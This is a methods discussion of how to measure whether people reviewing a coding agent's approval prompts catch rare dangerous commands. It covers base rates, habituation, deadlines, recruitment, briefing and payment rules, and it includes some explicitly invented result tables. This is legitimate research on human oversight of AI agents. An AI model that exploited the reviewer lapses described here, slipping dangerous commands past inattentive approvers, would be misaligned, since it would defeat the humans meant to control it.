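An approval study therefore has several base rates, one for each kind of danger. Suppose 10% of prompts are dangerous, but nearly all of those are deletions and only one would leak a password. Participants would watch for deletions and might still miss the password leak. Reports should give the frequency of each kind of danger as well as the total. Planted requests should also be of a kind that participants haven't just seen, unless the study is about familiar dangers.

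### Emails and mammograms

In the experiment closest to approval prompts, Sawyer and Hancock (2018, *Hacking The Human*) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

At 1%, though, each person received three attacks. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports a sample of 33 students. If the three groups were equal, the result at 1% comes from about 33 attacks on 11 people. That is enough to suggest an effect, but three points based on groups this small can't establish the shape of a curve.

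Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for their finding that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people get worse at spotting those that remain. The same could happen with an automatic reviewer that passes some decisions to a person. The filter can still reduce the number of dangerous prompts that get through. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and a person misses 30% of them, which lets 30 through. If a filter removes 90 of the 100, only five get through, even if the person's miss rate on the remaining ten rises to 50%.

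Professionals doing real work seem to show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

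The false alarm rate was also somewhat lower in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), which fits a stricter criterion. Sensitivity calculated from these figures is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, although with 50 cancers the difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than the base rate. They couldn't have changed the base rate alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

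The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. The researchers suspect that their task was too easy. A command that deletes the whole disk may also be easy to catch when it is rare, because it is so obviously dangerous that requiring more evidence before flagging a request would hardly matter.

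### Do the findings carry over to commands?

Neither Wauters nor Anthropic varied the base rate, so we can't tell from their results how much it matters for approval prompts. Wauters's players caught far more dangers than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies also differed in many other ways. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the base rate from 34% to 1% in the laboratory, misses rose by 30 percentage points. The gap between the two approval studies is over 50 points, so even an effect that large would leave more than 20 points unexplained.

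Rarity may also have the opposite effect for some commands. In classification tasks, people judge one item at a time rather than looking for a target among clutter, as they do in visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which one category became rarer and people got no feedback on whether their answers were right. They began including borderline cases in the rare category, so they reported it more readily than before. When they did get feedback, the usual low-prevalence effect came back. In two more lifelike tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, low prevalence without feedback produced no reliable shift in either direction.

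An approval prompt can involve both classification and search. Judging `rm -rf build/` is mostly classification, and a developer seldom learns whether a denial was necessary. As real dangers become rare, she might grow more nervous about harmless deletions. Finding the line that sends data away in a script further up the log is a search, and she might give up sooner when dangers are rare. Results from a study that used only one of these kinds of danger could easily fail to hold for the other, so base-rate experiments should include both and analyse them separately.

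Denying a command delays the person's own work, while reporting a tool in a picture does not. No one has tested how much this adds to the effect of rarity.

### A phishing trial that raised the base rate

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) handles this problem carefully but doesn't fully solve it. Microsoft tested its own product by having 167 security analysts each sort 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Five of the 25 emails in each queue (20%) were malicious, compared with about 12% in the original sample of reported emails. One group worked without the AI agent, one saw its verdicts, and one got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

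Bono argues that the results are not sensitive to the 20%. He measured the analysts' speed and accuracy separately for malicious and harmless emails, so he could recombine the measurements in any proportion. He also thought 20% wouldn't dramatically change what the group without the agent expected.

Recombining the results adjusts them for how often malicious emails appear, which matters a good deal. Analysts using an error-free agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without one at the 12% rate, but 4.0 times as many at 20%. It isn't clear that every figure was adjusted. Analysts without the agent caught 79% of malicious emails and wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless ones. If their answers are pooled, about 36% of their flags would be correct at a 20% base rate and 23% at 12%. Bono gives 42% for the 12% scenario. Averaging across analysts whose accuracy varied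 widely could produce that number, but it looks more like the unadjusted result. If so, the error makes the agent's advantage look smaller than it was.

The claim about expectations needs evidence on behaviour, which the trial can't provide because it used only one base rate. The claim is still plausible for a change from 20% to 12%. When Wolfe and colleagues lowered the base rate from 50% to 10%, misses rose by nine points. The step from 20% to 12% is about a third as big on a logarithmic scale, which suggests roughly three extra points of misses, and that wouldn't overturn Bono's conclusions. The same reasoning would be badly wrong for a study that used 20% to stand in for 1 in 1,000.

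The scoring gave analysts another reason to be suspicious. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. With five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, calling every email malicious would earn 20 points, the same as calling every email harmless. With three malicious emails out of 25, close to the real share, calling them all malicious would earn 12 points and calling them all harmless would earn 22. Raising the base rate without changing the points therefore made it much more attractive to flag every email.

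The base rate also changed within the session for the two groups with ordered queues. Four of their first five emails were malicious, but only one of the remaining 20 was. The agent had wrongly labelled that last malicious email harmless. Analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent in random order. Bono attributes this to analysts agreeing with the agent, which probably explains most of the difference. But the long run of harmless emails may also have made the malicious one easier to miss. A comparison with the group that had the same order without the labels could separate the two explanations, but the comparison Bono reports leaves that group out.

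### Ways to measure rare dangers

The simplest way to collect enough judgments of dangerous requests is to plant one such request in each person's session. With 50 prompts per session, 400 people then provide 400 of these judgments, instead of the 20 expected if 1 in 1,000 requests were dangerous. But the result still applies to only one level of suspicion, which depends partly on what participants expected at the start.

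To find out how much the base rate matters, researchers have to vary it. Suppose 1,200 people each answer 50 prompts without feedback, and the last prompt is the same planted dangerous request for everyone. Among the first 49, one group sees no dangerous requests, another sees five and a third sees 17. The catch rate on the final request shows the effect of the earlier dangerous requests, and a difference of about seven percentage points between two groups would be hard to attribute to chance. As in any planted-request study, some people in each group should get a closely matched harmless request instead.

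Results at several base rates also let researchers guess, though not reliably, how often people would miss rarer dangers. In the tool search, misses rose from 16% to 30% as the base rate fell from 10% to 1%. If that trend continued, misses would reach 44% at a base rate of 0.1%. But Airport Scanner's players missed 73% of items about that rare.

A long run of safe requests before a planted dangerous command makes a session more realistic, but it also makes missed commands harder to explain. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands later in a session, perhaps because they were tired, or perhaps because they had learned that the agent never did anything bad. Researchers could separate these causes by showing half the participants a few obvious dangers along the way, while keeping the total number of prompts the same. If that group catches far more planted commands at the end than the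 other group, expectation is a large part of the cause, but if it does no better, tiredness is the more likely explanation.

Telling participants in the briefing that dangers are rare can't replace the run of 50 safe prompts, although it would take less time. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their searching differently from expectations they get from instructions.

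Practice rounds need care for the same reason. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. It also increased false alarms. A practice round full of dangerous commands would probably have the same effects on participants in an approval study, so the researchers would be measuring the catch rate of people who had just been warned. Practice should therefore use safe requests, unless the researchers want to test the warning itself.

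Feedback during the main session is a problem at any base rate. In the pooled results of Caruso and colleagues, telling people after every answer whether they were right increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation. When dangers are rare, people keep hearing that "safe" was correct. In a game like Wauters's, each penalty for approving a danger reminds players how common dangers are.

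Evidence from medicine isn't encouraging for any company hoping to keep developers alert by permanently planting test requests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted test scans) did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

The mammogram study is the best model for measuring how people judge very rare dangers, though. Researchers can't afford to pay for 8,000 sessions, but they can plant dangerous requests in work that developers are already doing. Suppose 100 developers consent to the study and each answer 50 prompts a day. Over four months of 20 working days each, they complete 8,000 days of work. One planted request per developer per month adds a danger about once in every 1,000 prompts and yields 400 judgments by the end. The software must run the agent's original command whenever someone approves a planted request, and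 tell anyone who denies one that it was a test, so that they don't waste time investigating. Evans and colleagues did much the same, revealing a planted case only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. Each reveal gives feedback, however, and developers who sit together will talk about it. The first planted request each person sees therefore gives the cleanest measurement, and researchers should report it separately from the other three.

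## Time limits and session length

People tend to miss more dangerous requests as a session goes on, and studies often put this down to fatigue. That one word can cover at least four different things:

- **Haste:** the person has too little time and answers before reading properly.
- **Loss of vigilance:** the person's attention lapses after a long time spent watching.
- **Habituation:** the person responds less to a prompt because it looks like all the earlier ones.
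- **Learning:** the person has seen nearly every request turn out safe, so they want stronger evidence before denying the next one.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who described skipping review when they were short of time and clicking through familiar prompts. A later deadline might fix the skipped reviews, but it would do little to stop people clicking through familiar prompts.

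| Cause | Misses should rise with | Time spent on each prompt | What should restore the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Pressure from the clock, even on the first prompt | Short whenever time is tight | More time |
| Loss of vigilance | Minutes on the job, even with few prompts | Erratic, with some long pauses | A rest |
| Habituation | Number of similar prompts | Shrinks, then recovers if the prompt looks different | A changed prompt and, partly, a rest |
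| Learning | Number of safe requests | Shrinks, and stays short if the prompt looks different | Meeting a few real dangers |

Boredom, habituation and confidence that the agent is safe all lead people to deny fewer requests, both dangerous and safe, so counting errors won't tell these causes apart. Researchers have to change something, such as the prompt's appearance, and see whether people's performance recovers.

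### What older experiments found

The effect of a deadline can be fairly small. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, had 224 university students and staff judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. They told some participants they had five minutes for all 36, about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took around 10 to 15 minutes. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.00 with the deadline and 1.19 without it. For someone who leans towards neither answer, that means getting 69% of the emails right instead of 72%. A tighter limit might reduce accuracy more.

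Research on vigilance began with a military problem. *Workload Transition* describes how radar operators on long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched, despite being well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

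Mackworth's observers had no cue for when to look, so his task is more like watching an agent that acts without asking for approval than answering approval prompts. People who answer prompts may still lose vigilance, but habituation seems a more likely problem for them.

The best evidence on habituation comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked Android apps on their own phones. A warning before each download listed the app's permissions. The students had already passed a quiz on four permissions they should refuse, such as deleting their photos. They saw about five warnings per weekday, and 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

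One group saw a warning that always looked the same, although the permissions on it changed, while the other saw one whose appearance changed each time. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the first group refused 55% and the second 76%.

Rarity can't explain this decline, because risky apps remained common throughout. The researchers assigned the two designs at random, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. However, 32 of the original 134 students dropped out, and one group may have lost more careless students than the other. The 11-point fall in the second group needs another explanation. Some students may have got bored. Others may have concluded that the warnings were empty, because they saw nothing bad happen after installing a risky app.

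Approval prompts resemble an unchanging warning because the box and the question stay the same, even though the command differs each time. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to a security warning. When a dangerous command appears in the same box, a developer who has approved fifty test runs may treat it as another test run.

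Rest from warnings seems to help people refuse risky apps. In the app experiment, the odds that a student would refuse one roughly doubled after at least a day without warnings. But this result is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction.

Vance and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which fifteen people viewed security warnings and other software images in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Most of the images were repeats, but each day's set included 20 new ones as a control. Tiredness would weaken responses to new and repeated images alike, so comparing the two isolates the effect of repetition.

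Their eye-tracking data suggest that habituation begins early. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, and more than half of that drop had happened by the second day. People in an approval study may have partly habituated by the fifth prompt, so comparing prompt 5 with prompt 60 could understate the total effect.

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded from a five-day experiment that single-session studies are valid proxies for longer ones. That is reassuring for researchers who can run only one session per person, but a single session can't show how much attention returns overnight.

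*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to compare a system that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for five hundred. The model assumes that the reviewer tires with each request. The paper acknowledges that its results don't come from studies of people, so they don't show that people would be more careful if they saw fewer prompts.

One small comparison with real people points the other way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group answered 18 prompts in an average of 142 seconds, about 8 seconds each. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions, and people answered the other ten prompts in 120 seconds, 12 seconds each. The second group approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for the first. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no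 sign that fewer prompts helped. Eighteen prompts may be too few to wear anyone down, or people may have relaxed because a model was already checking some of the actions.

### The rise at the end of the game

Scale X invites people to find their "permission fatigue rating" by playing a one-minute round of "Continue? Y/N". On scalex.dev, Alex Wauters plots how often players missed dangers at each point in a run, grouping runs with similar numbers of completed commands. In every group, misses fall over the first couple of commands and rise again towards the end. Wauters sees signs of fatigue in this, but acknowledges that the clock running out might also be responsible.

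Time pressure explains the late rise in errors better than repetition does. One player might complete six commands before time runs out, while a faster player might complete fifteen. If repetition caused the rise, both would get worse at about the same command number. Instead, each group gets worse near the end of its own run, when little time is left. A minute is also very short for a loss of vigilance. The early improvement may come from players getting used to the screen, or from learning that this agent is dangerous unusually often.

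Grouping runs by the number of commands completed creates another problem, because that number depends on both speed and mistakes. A run with few completed commands could come from a careful reader or from someone who kept triggering the freeze that follows an error.

The freeze can even make the miss rate rise at the end of a run when players aren't getting worse. Suppose a player always misses 30% of dangerous commands, takes six seconds per command, and is frozen for two more seconds after each miss. The next answer comes eight seconds after a miss but six seconds after a catch, so time is more likely to run out after a miss. When the last command in a run is dangerous, the player would have missed it about 36% of the time. The effect is limited to the last command, so it can't explain a rise that starts earlier.

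A better version of the game would give half the players 12 commands and no clock. If their misses still rose by the twelfth command, time pressure couldn't be the reason. For players with a clock, the game could randomly vary the length of the run and record the seconds remaining at each answer, which would separate the effect of the clock from that of the number of commands.

### From 17% to 5%

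Anthropic's testers, who worked through far more prompts than the game's players, blocked about 17% of planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether individual testers got worse over time.

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers are behind each figure. If every tester belonged to one of the two groups, the overall catch rate of 13.6% implies that about 300 testers saw the command late and about 15 of them blocked it. With those numbers, the difference wouldn't be due to chance, but it might be if the late group contained only a few dozen people.

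Auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session had run, which suggests that the later commands weren't much harder to recognise. But it doesn't show that the testers in the two groups were alike.

Anthropic says the swap came "partway through" each session, but doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random or whether testers with long sessions differed from the rest. If every tester worked for the same length of time and the vendor made the swap about halfway through, the testers who clicked fastest would get through the most prompts, so they would make up most of the late group.

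A change in the mix of careful and hasty testers could produce the entire decline. For example, careful testers might always block 20% of planted commands and hasty testers always 5%. An early group that is 80% careful and 20% hasty would then block 17%, while a late group that is all hasty would block 5%, even though no individual's judgment had changed.

The bias could also run the other way. Some people may have had long sessions because they kept checking the agent's work and asking for changes, and they would probably be better than average at catching dangers. The real decline would then be steeper than the published one.

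Even if the vendor did place the commands at random, the cause would remain unclear. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester may be bored, used to the box, convinced that the agent is safe, or in a hurry to finish. The rate at which testers denied ordinary prompts would help explain the change. If they denied 3% of ordinary prompts early on and 0.5% later, d′ would be about 0.93 both times, and they would only have become more willing to approve everything. If they still denied 3% later, d′ would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24, and they would have nearly lost the ability to tell the planted command from an ordinary one.

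Records of real work have similar problems. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The paper emphasises a larger rise, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest. But it seems to pool everyone's reviews and divide them by their place in each person's sequence, so the latest tenth would include only people who had done many reviews. The smaller rise is more trustworthy because it compares the same people earlier and later.

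Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, which Yu and colleagues interpret as less inspection. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a submission sat unread.

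### A design that separates the causes

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by randomizing when each person sees the planted request. Suppose everyone does the same scripted coding job, with about 65 prompts over a little more than half an hour. Before the session starts, the software randomly assigns each person to see the planted request after either 5 or 60 ordinary prompts. In each group, two thirds see a dangerous command and one third see a harmless swap.

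All participants should continue to the end of the session, including those who have already seen their planted request. If researchers sent those people home, the late group would include only people patient enough to get that far, while the early group would include everyone else. Because the session continues, the agent's output after the planted request must be consistent with what the participant saw, so that it doesn't reveal the swap.

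The job shouldn't get harder as it goes on. Researchers at Binghamton University had 977 people look for phishing messages while remembering other information, and detection fell sharply when they had a lot to remember. To balance out differences in difficulty, half the participants should do the parts of the job in reverse order. The study of user-authored policies also used two orders, so that the unrequested actions didn't cluster at the end.

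Half of each group should also work under a deadline for each prompt. These participants could earn a small bonus for every prompt they answer within eight seconds, starting with the first. The other half would get the same average bonus regardless of speed. The deadline applies to each prompt because one limit for the whole session would put the most pressure on people at the end, as in the game.

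This gives four groups, which show the effects of the deadline and of the number of earlier prompts. Four more groups, all without a deadline and all with a late planted request, help explain any decline:

- One group sees only five ordinary prompts in the first half hour, because the software approves the other commands automatically.
- One takes a ten-minute break just before the planted request.
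- One sees a prompt whose appearance changes every time. Changing only the planted prompt would give it away.
- One meets five obvious dangers among the 60 earlier prompts.

With 300 people in each group, 200 see the dangerous command and 100 see the harmless one. The first four groups need 1,200 people and all eight need 2,400. The results below are invented:

| Group | Deny the dangerous command | Deny the harmless swap | Typical time on the prompt |
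|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 10% | 9 s |
| Early, with deadline | 42% | 11% | 5 s |
| Late | 30% | 5% | 4 s |
| Late, with deadline | 22% | 6% | 3 s |
| Late, few earlier prompts | 46% | 9% | 8 s |
| Late, after a break | 34% | 6% | 5 s |
| Late, changing appearance | 43% | 8% | 7 s |
| Late, obvious dangers earlier | 33% | 7% | 4 s |

Without a deadline, the catch rate falls by 20 points between the early and late groups. Most of that fall disappears when people spend the same half hour with few prompts, so time spent isn't the main cause. Changing the prompt's appearance recovers 13 points, while the obvious dangers recover only 3. Each of these differences is uncertain by nine or ten points either way, so the 13-point recovery is probably real, but the 3-point recovery may be noise. Habituation is the best explanation for most of the decline, though learning would have been if the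 two recoveries had been reversed.

The deadline lowers the catch rate by 8 points both early and late in the session, and the average of the two effects is uncertain by about 6.5 points either way. That is enough to conclude that haste does some harm, but it is much harder to determine whether it does more harm late in a session. With groups of this size, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points. The early and late effects would have to differ by about 20 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would require nearly four times as many people.

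Pilot testing should find commands that about half of people catch early in a session, because detection of harder commands has little room to fall. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three phishing experiments, the last of which varied both the number of emails and the share that were phishing. A heavy email load reduced accuracy when half the emails were phishing. But detection was close to chance in all three experiments, so any further drop in accuracy from rarer phishing would have been hard to see.

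The software should time each prompt only while its window is in front. This can still overstate reading time, since someone can leave a prompt open and look at their phone. The measurement is most useful for comparing the same person's early and late prompts.

A two-day version could show whether attention recovers overnight. Researchers would ask 600 people to attend both days. A randomly chosen half would see the planted request after 60 prompts on the first day, and the other half would see it after five prompts on the second. Some people won't come back, so the main comparison should include only those who attend both days. If a far larger share of the second group catches the request, a night's rest has reversed at least part of the decline.

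## Recruiting, briefing and paying participants

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If skill matters as much as it seemed to there, a study's result depends heavily on who takes part. At those rates, a group with four beginners for every advanced programmer would fix 25% of the defects overall, while a group with four advanced programmers for every beginner would fix 49%.

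### Players, panels and working developers

People who play a public game have chosen to test themselves. Wauters announced "Continue? Y/N" on a programmers' forum, so his players probably knew more about commands than the average user of a coding agent, and may have cared more about security. Nobody knows how many people looked at the game and decided not to play.

Paid panels give researchers more control. They can limit each person to one session, select by occupation and fill several hundred places in days. But panel members earn money by finishing studies, so they gain from working fast and from claiming whatever skills a study asks for. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited people with programming skills through the panel company Prolific to compare plans for repairing damage caused by an agent. Agreement between two people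 rating the same pair of plans was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to people valuing different things in a plan, but gaps in technical knowledge would also lower agreement, and kappa can't separate the two causes.

Working developers are the closest match to the people approval prompts are meant for, but they are also the hardest to recruit. All six recommendations in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) concern recruitment and realism. Employers have to agree to take part, and a firm that volunteers may take security more seriously than most. Studies of existing records can also suffer from self-selection. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without manual approval, it used only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data, which may leave out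 some of the most cautious users.

A sensible plan is to try out requests on players, use a panel to compare designs, and then check the main result on a smaller number of working developers.

Panel researchers often add attention checks, such as a question that tells people which answer to pick, and drop anyone who fails. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) warn in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* that this may remove people whom a phishing study ought to include. The problem is at least as bad in approval studies, because clicking yes without reading is part of what they measure. If 800 attentive people catch 25% of planted commands and 200 careless ones catch 5%, the true rate is 21%, but dropping the careless people raises the reported rate to 25%. Researchers should exclude bots and people who never attempted the coding task, and keep everyone else.

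### Screening for command-line skill

"Are you a developer?" is a poor screening question because anyone can see which answer gets them in. A short test of ordinary commands is better. It shouldn't mention deletion, passwords or attacks, which would hint at the purpose of the study. Some possible questions:

- In `npm test && npm run build`, what happens to the build if a test fails?
- After `cp notes.txt ../archive/`, is the original file still where it was?
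- What does `grep -r "timeout" src/` print?

Someone guessing on five questions with four options each has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least four right. The bigger worry is that applicants can paste the questions into a chatbot. A live task is harder to fake. Researchers could give each applicant a browser terminal, ask them to find which of 20 files contains a certain word and move it to another folder, and record what they type. Someone who pastes in a finished command after a long pause may have had help. It's worth trying the test first on a dozen known developers and a dozen people who have never used a command line, and replacing any question that both groups answer equally well.

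The skill cut-off depends on who the results are for. A company whose coding agent attracts beginners shouldn't exclude them, since they will see its prompts. It should recruit enough people at each skill level to report the levels separately. With 100 people per level, each catch rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points.

Researchers should report results by test score, years of command-line use and experience with agents, because job titles and qualifications can mislead. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons and colleagues tested how 117 people handled email and found that those with formal training in information systems did worse overall.

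### What the briefing gives away

That experiment was mainly meant to test whether people behave differently when they know what a study is about. All participants played a role and managed the same 50 emails, some of them phishing. Half knew beforehand that the study was assessing their ability to identify phishing emails.

The informed half handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. Parsons and colleagues report that the informed participants had higher sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, and that the improvement did not come from a bias towards calling emails phishing.

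That is a bigger problem for researchers than a change in criterion would have been. If a warning about dangerous requests only made people readier to say no, researchers could still use informed participants to estimate sensitivity. But if it makes people read more carefully, the study measures how well they judge requests when they are looking for dangerous ones, and researchers can't tell how well they would have done without the warning.

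Later papers have sometimes misreported this result. For example, *Creative Persuasion*, a phishing study with 340 online workers, cites Parsons and colleagues for the claim that informed people raise more false alerts, but they did not conclude that.

*Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* and *The design of phishing studies* appear to describe the same experiment, so the evidence is also thinner than the number of papers suggests. Both report the same advantage for informed participants, from a sample of 117 people, half of them informed.

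A later field trial in health care, *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, gave some staff a brief prompt designed to make them more careful, then sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Of those who got the prompt, 44% clicked, compared with 65% of the control group. The groups were small, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving people such a prompt is also different from telling them that they are in a phishing study.

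Even a study's setting can make participants more wary. *Real or bogus* tested university staff as part of a security education programme, and acknowledges that they may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

Researchers usually hide a study's aim behind another task. In *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023), participants played a personal assistant sorting an absent boss's email into folders. Afterwards they labelled the same emails as phishing or not. Participants in a planted-request study can likewise judge the planted command again at the end. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) presented its experiment as a survey of email habits and showed each person five emails, only one of which was phishing.

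Participants can see through a cover story without the researchers noticing, so researchers should ask them what they thought the study was about before revealing its purpose. They can then report the catch rate with and without those who guessed the purpose. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) asked participants afterwards how realistic a simulated inbox had felt and whether they had handled it like their own. Good ratings are reassuring, but people can find a simulation realistic and still know that nothing in it belongs to them.

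Researchers could easily measure how the briefing affects approval decisions by randomly splitting participants into three equal groups. They would tell the first group only about the coding task, the second that some requests might be harmful, and the third that exactly one would be. Comparing the groups' catch rates and false block rates would show how much openly announced tests, such as browser games, are likely to overstate the care people take in everyday use.

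### Real accounts and borrowed ones

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people take more care when they have something of their own to lose. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, mostly students, and gave each five online banking tasks. Some used their own accounts. Others played a doctor with a test account, and some of these also read that the doctor cared about keeping his password safe.

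In the last three tasks, the researchers gave increasingly obvious signs that the login page might be fake. First they removed the browser's signs of a secure connection. Then they removed the customer's chosen picture, which the bank displayed to prove the page was genuine. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page security warning, which people could click past.

| Group | Entered the password despite the warning page |
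|---|---|
| Playing a role | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Playing a role, told that the character cares about security | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Using their own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Schechter and colleagues conclude that role players behaved significantly less securely than participants who used their own accounts. The difference is significant when they combine the two role-playing groups (P = 0.037), but the difference between the own-account group and the ordinary role players could easily be chance (P = 0.184). Much of the combined difference comes from the role players who were told about security, who behaved least securely.

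The result also depends on three people in the own-account group whom the researchers left out. All three said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the monitoring software hadn't recorded it. If they did enter them, the own-account figure becomes 11 of 25, or 44%, and its gap from the combined role players shrinks from 27 points to 19, which could be due to chance. If they didn't, the figure is 32% and the gap is wider. Real stakes probably make people more careful, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

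Real stakes also made little difference when the warning signs were subtle. When the signs of a secure connection were missing, everyone whose response the researchers could verify still logged in, including 27 people using their own accounts. When the picture disappeared, 23 of 25 people still entered the password to their own bank account. Caring about the outcome doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a problem or doesn't know what it means. In an approval study, real stakes would probably make more difference for a command that plainly deletes a home folder than for a leak hidden in a script.

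Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the study exaggerated how often people ignore warnings. The participants had answered a flyer about improving online banking and received banking tasks on paper in a Harvard classroom. Patrick argues that volunteers in this setting want to please the researchers and finish, and refusing to log in meant failing the task. Patrick also thinks the most cautious people had already dropped out. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and another five said they couldn't remember their login details, which may have been an excuse. One reader replied that people who worry about privacy don't necessarily notice security warnings, and that people do forget passwords.

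Patrick's objections weaken the 36% as an estimate of everyday behaviour more than they weaken the comparison between groups, because all three groups worked in the same setting. He suggests making the login a small step in a larger job, such as preparing an investment plan. In a coding task with approval prompts, each approval is already a small step in a larger job. But his point about refusal still applies, because participants may approve a bad command if they think they can't finish the task without it, so the agent should find another way to continue after every denial.

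*The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), from the computer security laboratory LERSSE, describes a related problem in a study of browser warnings. Participants behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life, and they said this was because the laboratory felt safe. Some of the difference may be because people describe themselves as more careful than they are.

An approval study could test the effect of ownership directly by having half the developers work on their own project and half on a stranger's. Both groups would see the same planted text, and nothing dangerous would run. With about 100 people in each group, the study would usually detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%.

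### Choosing a scoring rule

Pay can give participants something to lose when nothing else is at risk. But participants also infer from any system of rewards and penalties how suspicious they should be, and the game's first players soon found that they could score well by denying every request.

Designers can work out the best strategy in advance. Let a caught danger earn C and a missed one lose M, and let an approved safe request earn A and a blocked one lose B. If a participant thinks a request has a probability p of being dangerous, the average value of each answer is:

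deny = pC − (1 − p)B

approve = (1 − p)A − pM

Denying pays better whenever p is greater than (A + B) / (A + B + C + M).

In a session of 50 requests, five of them dangerous, a lopsided rule might pay $1 for catching a danger, deduct $1 for missing one, deduct 2 cents for blocking a safe request and pay nothing for approving one. Participants should then deny a request if they think the chance of danger is above 0.02 / 2.02, or about 1%. A balanced rule might pay 45 cents for a correct decision on a dangerous request and deduct 45 cents for a wrong one. For safe requests, both amounts would be 5 cents. That raises the threshold to 0.10 / 1.00, or 10%, the same as the base rate.

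| Strategy | Pay under the lopsided rule | Pay under the balanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deny everything | $4.10 | $0 |
| Approve everything | −$5.00 | $0 |
| Catch 80% of dangers, block 10% of safe requests | $2.91 | $3.15 |
| Make no mistakes | $5.00 | $4.50 |

Under the lopsided rule, participants earn $1.19 more by denying everything than by reading carefully but imperfectly, and denying everything is also faster. Under the balanced rule, average pay is $4.50 times (catch rate minus false block rate), so someone who ignores the requests earns nothing on average, whatever share they deny.

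To balance a payment rule at another base rate, the designer multiplies the stake on a safe request by the number of safe requests for each dangerous one. With one dangerous request among 50 and 5 cents at stake on each safe one, participants should gain $2.45 for catching the dangerous request and lose $2.45 for missing it. A fixed fee keeps anyone's total pay from being negative. Even a balanced rule encourages a particular level of suspicion, which may not match real work, so researchers should publish the rule alongside the catch rate.

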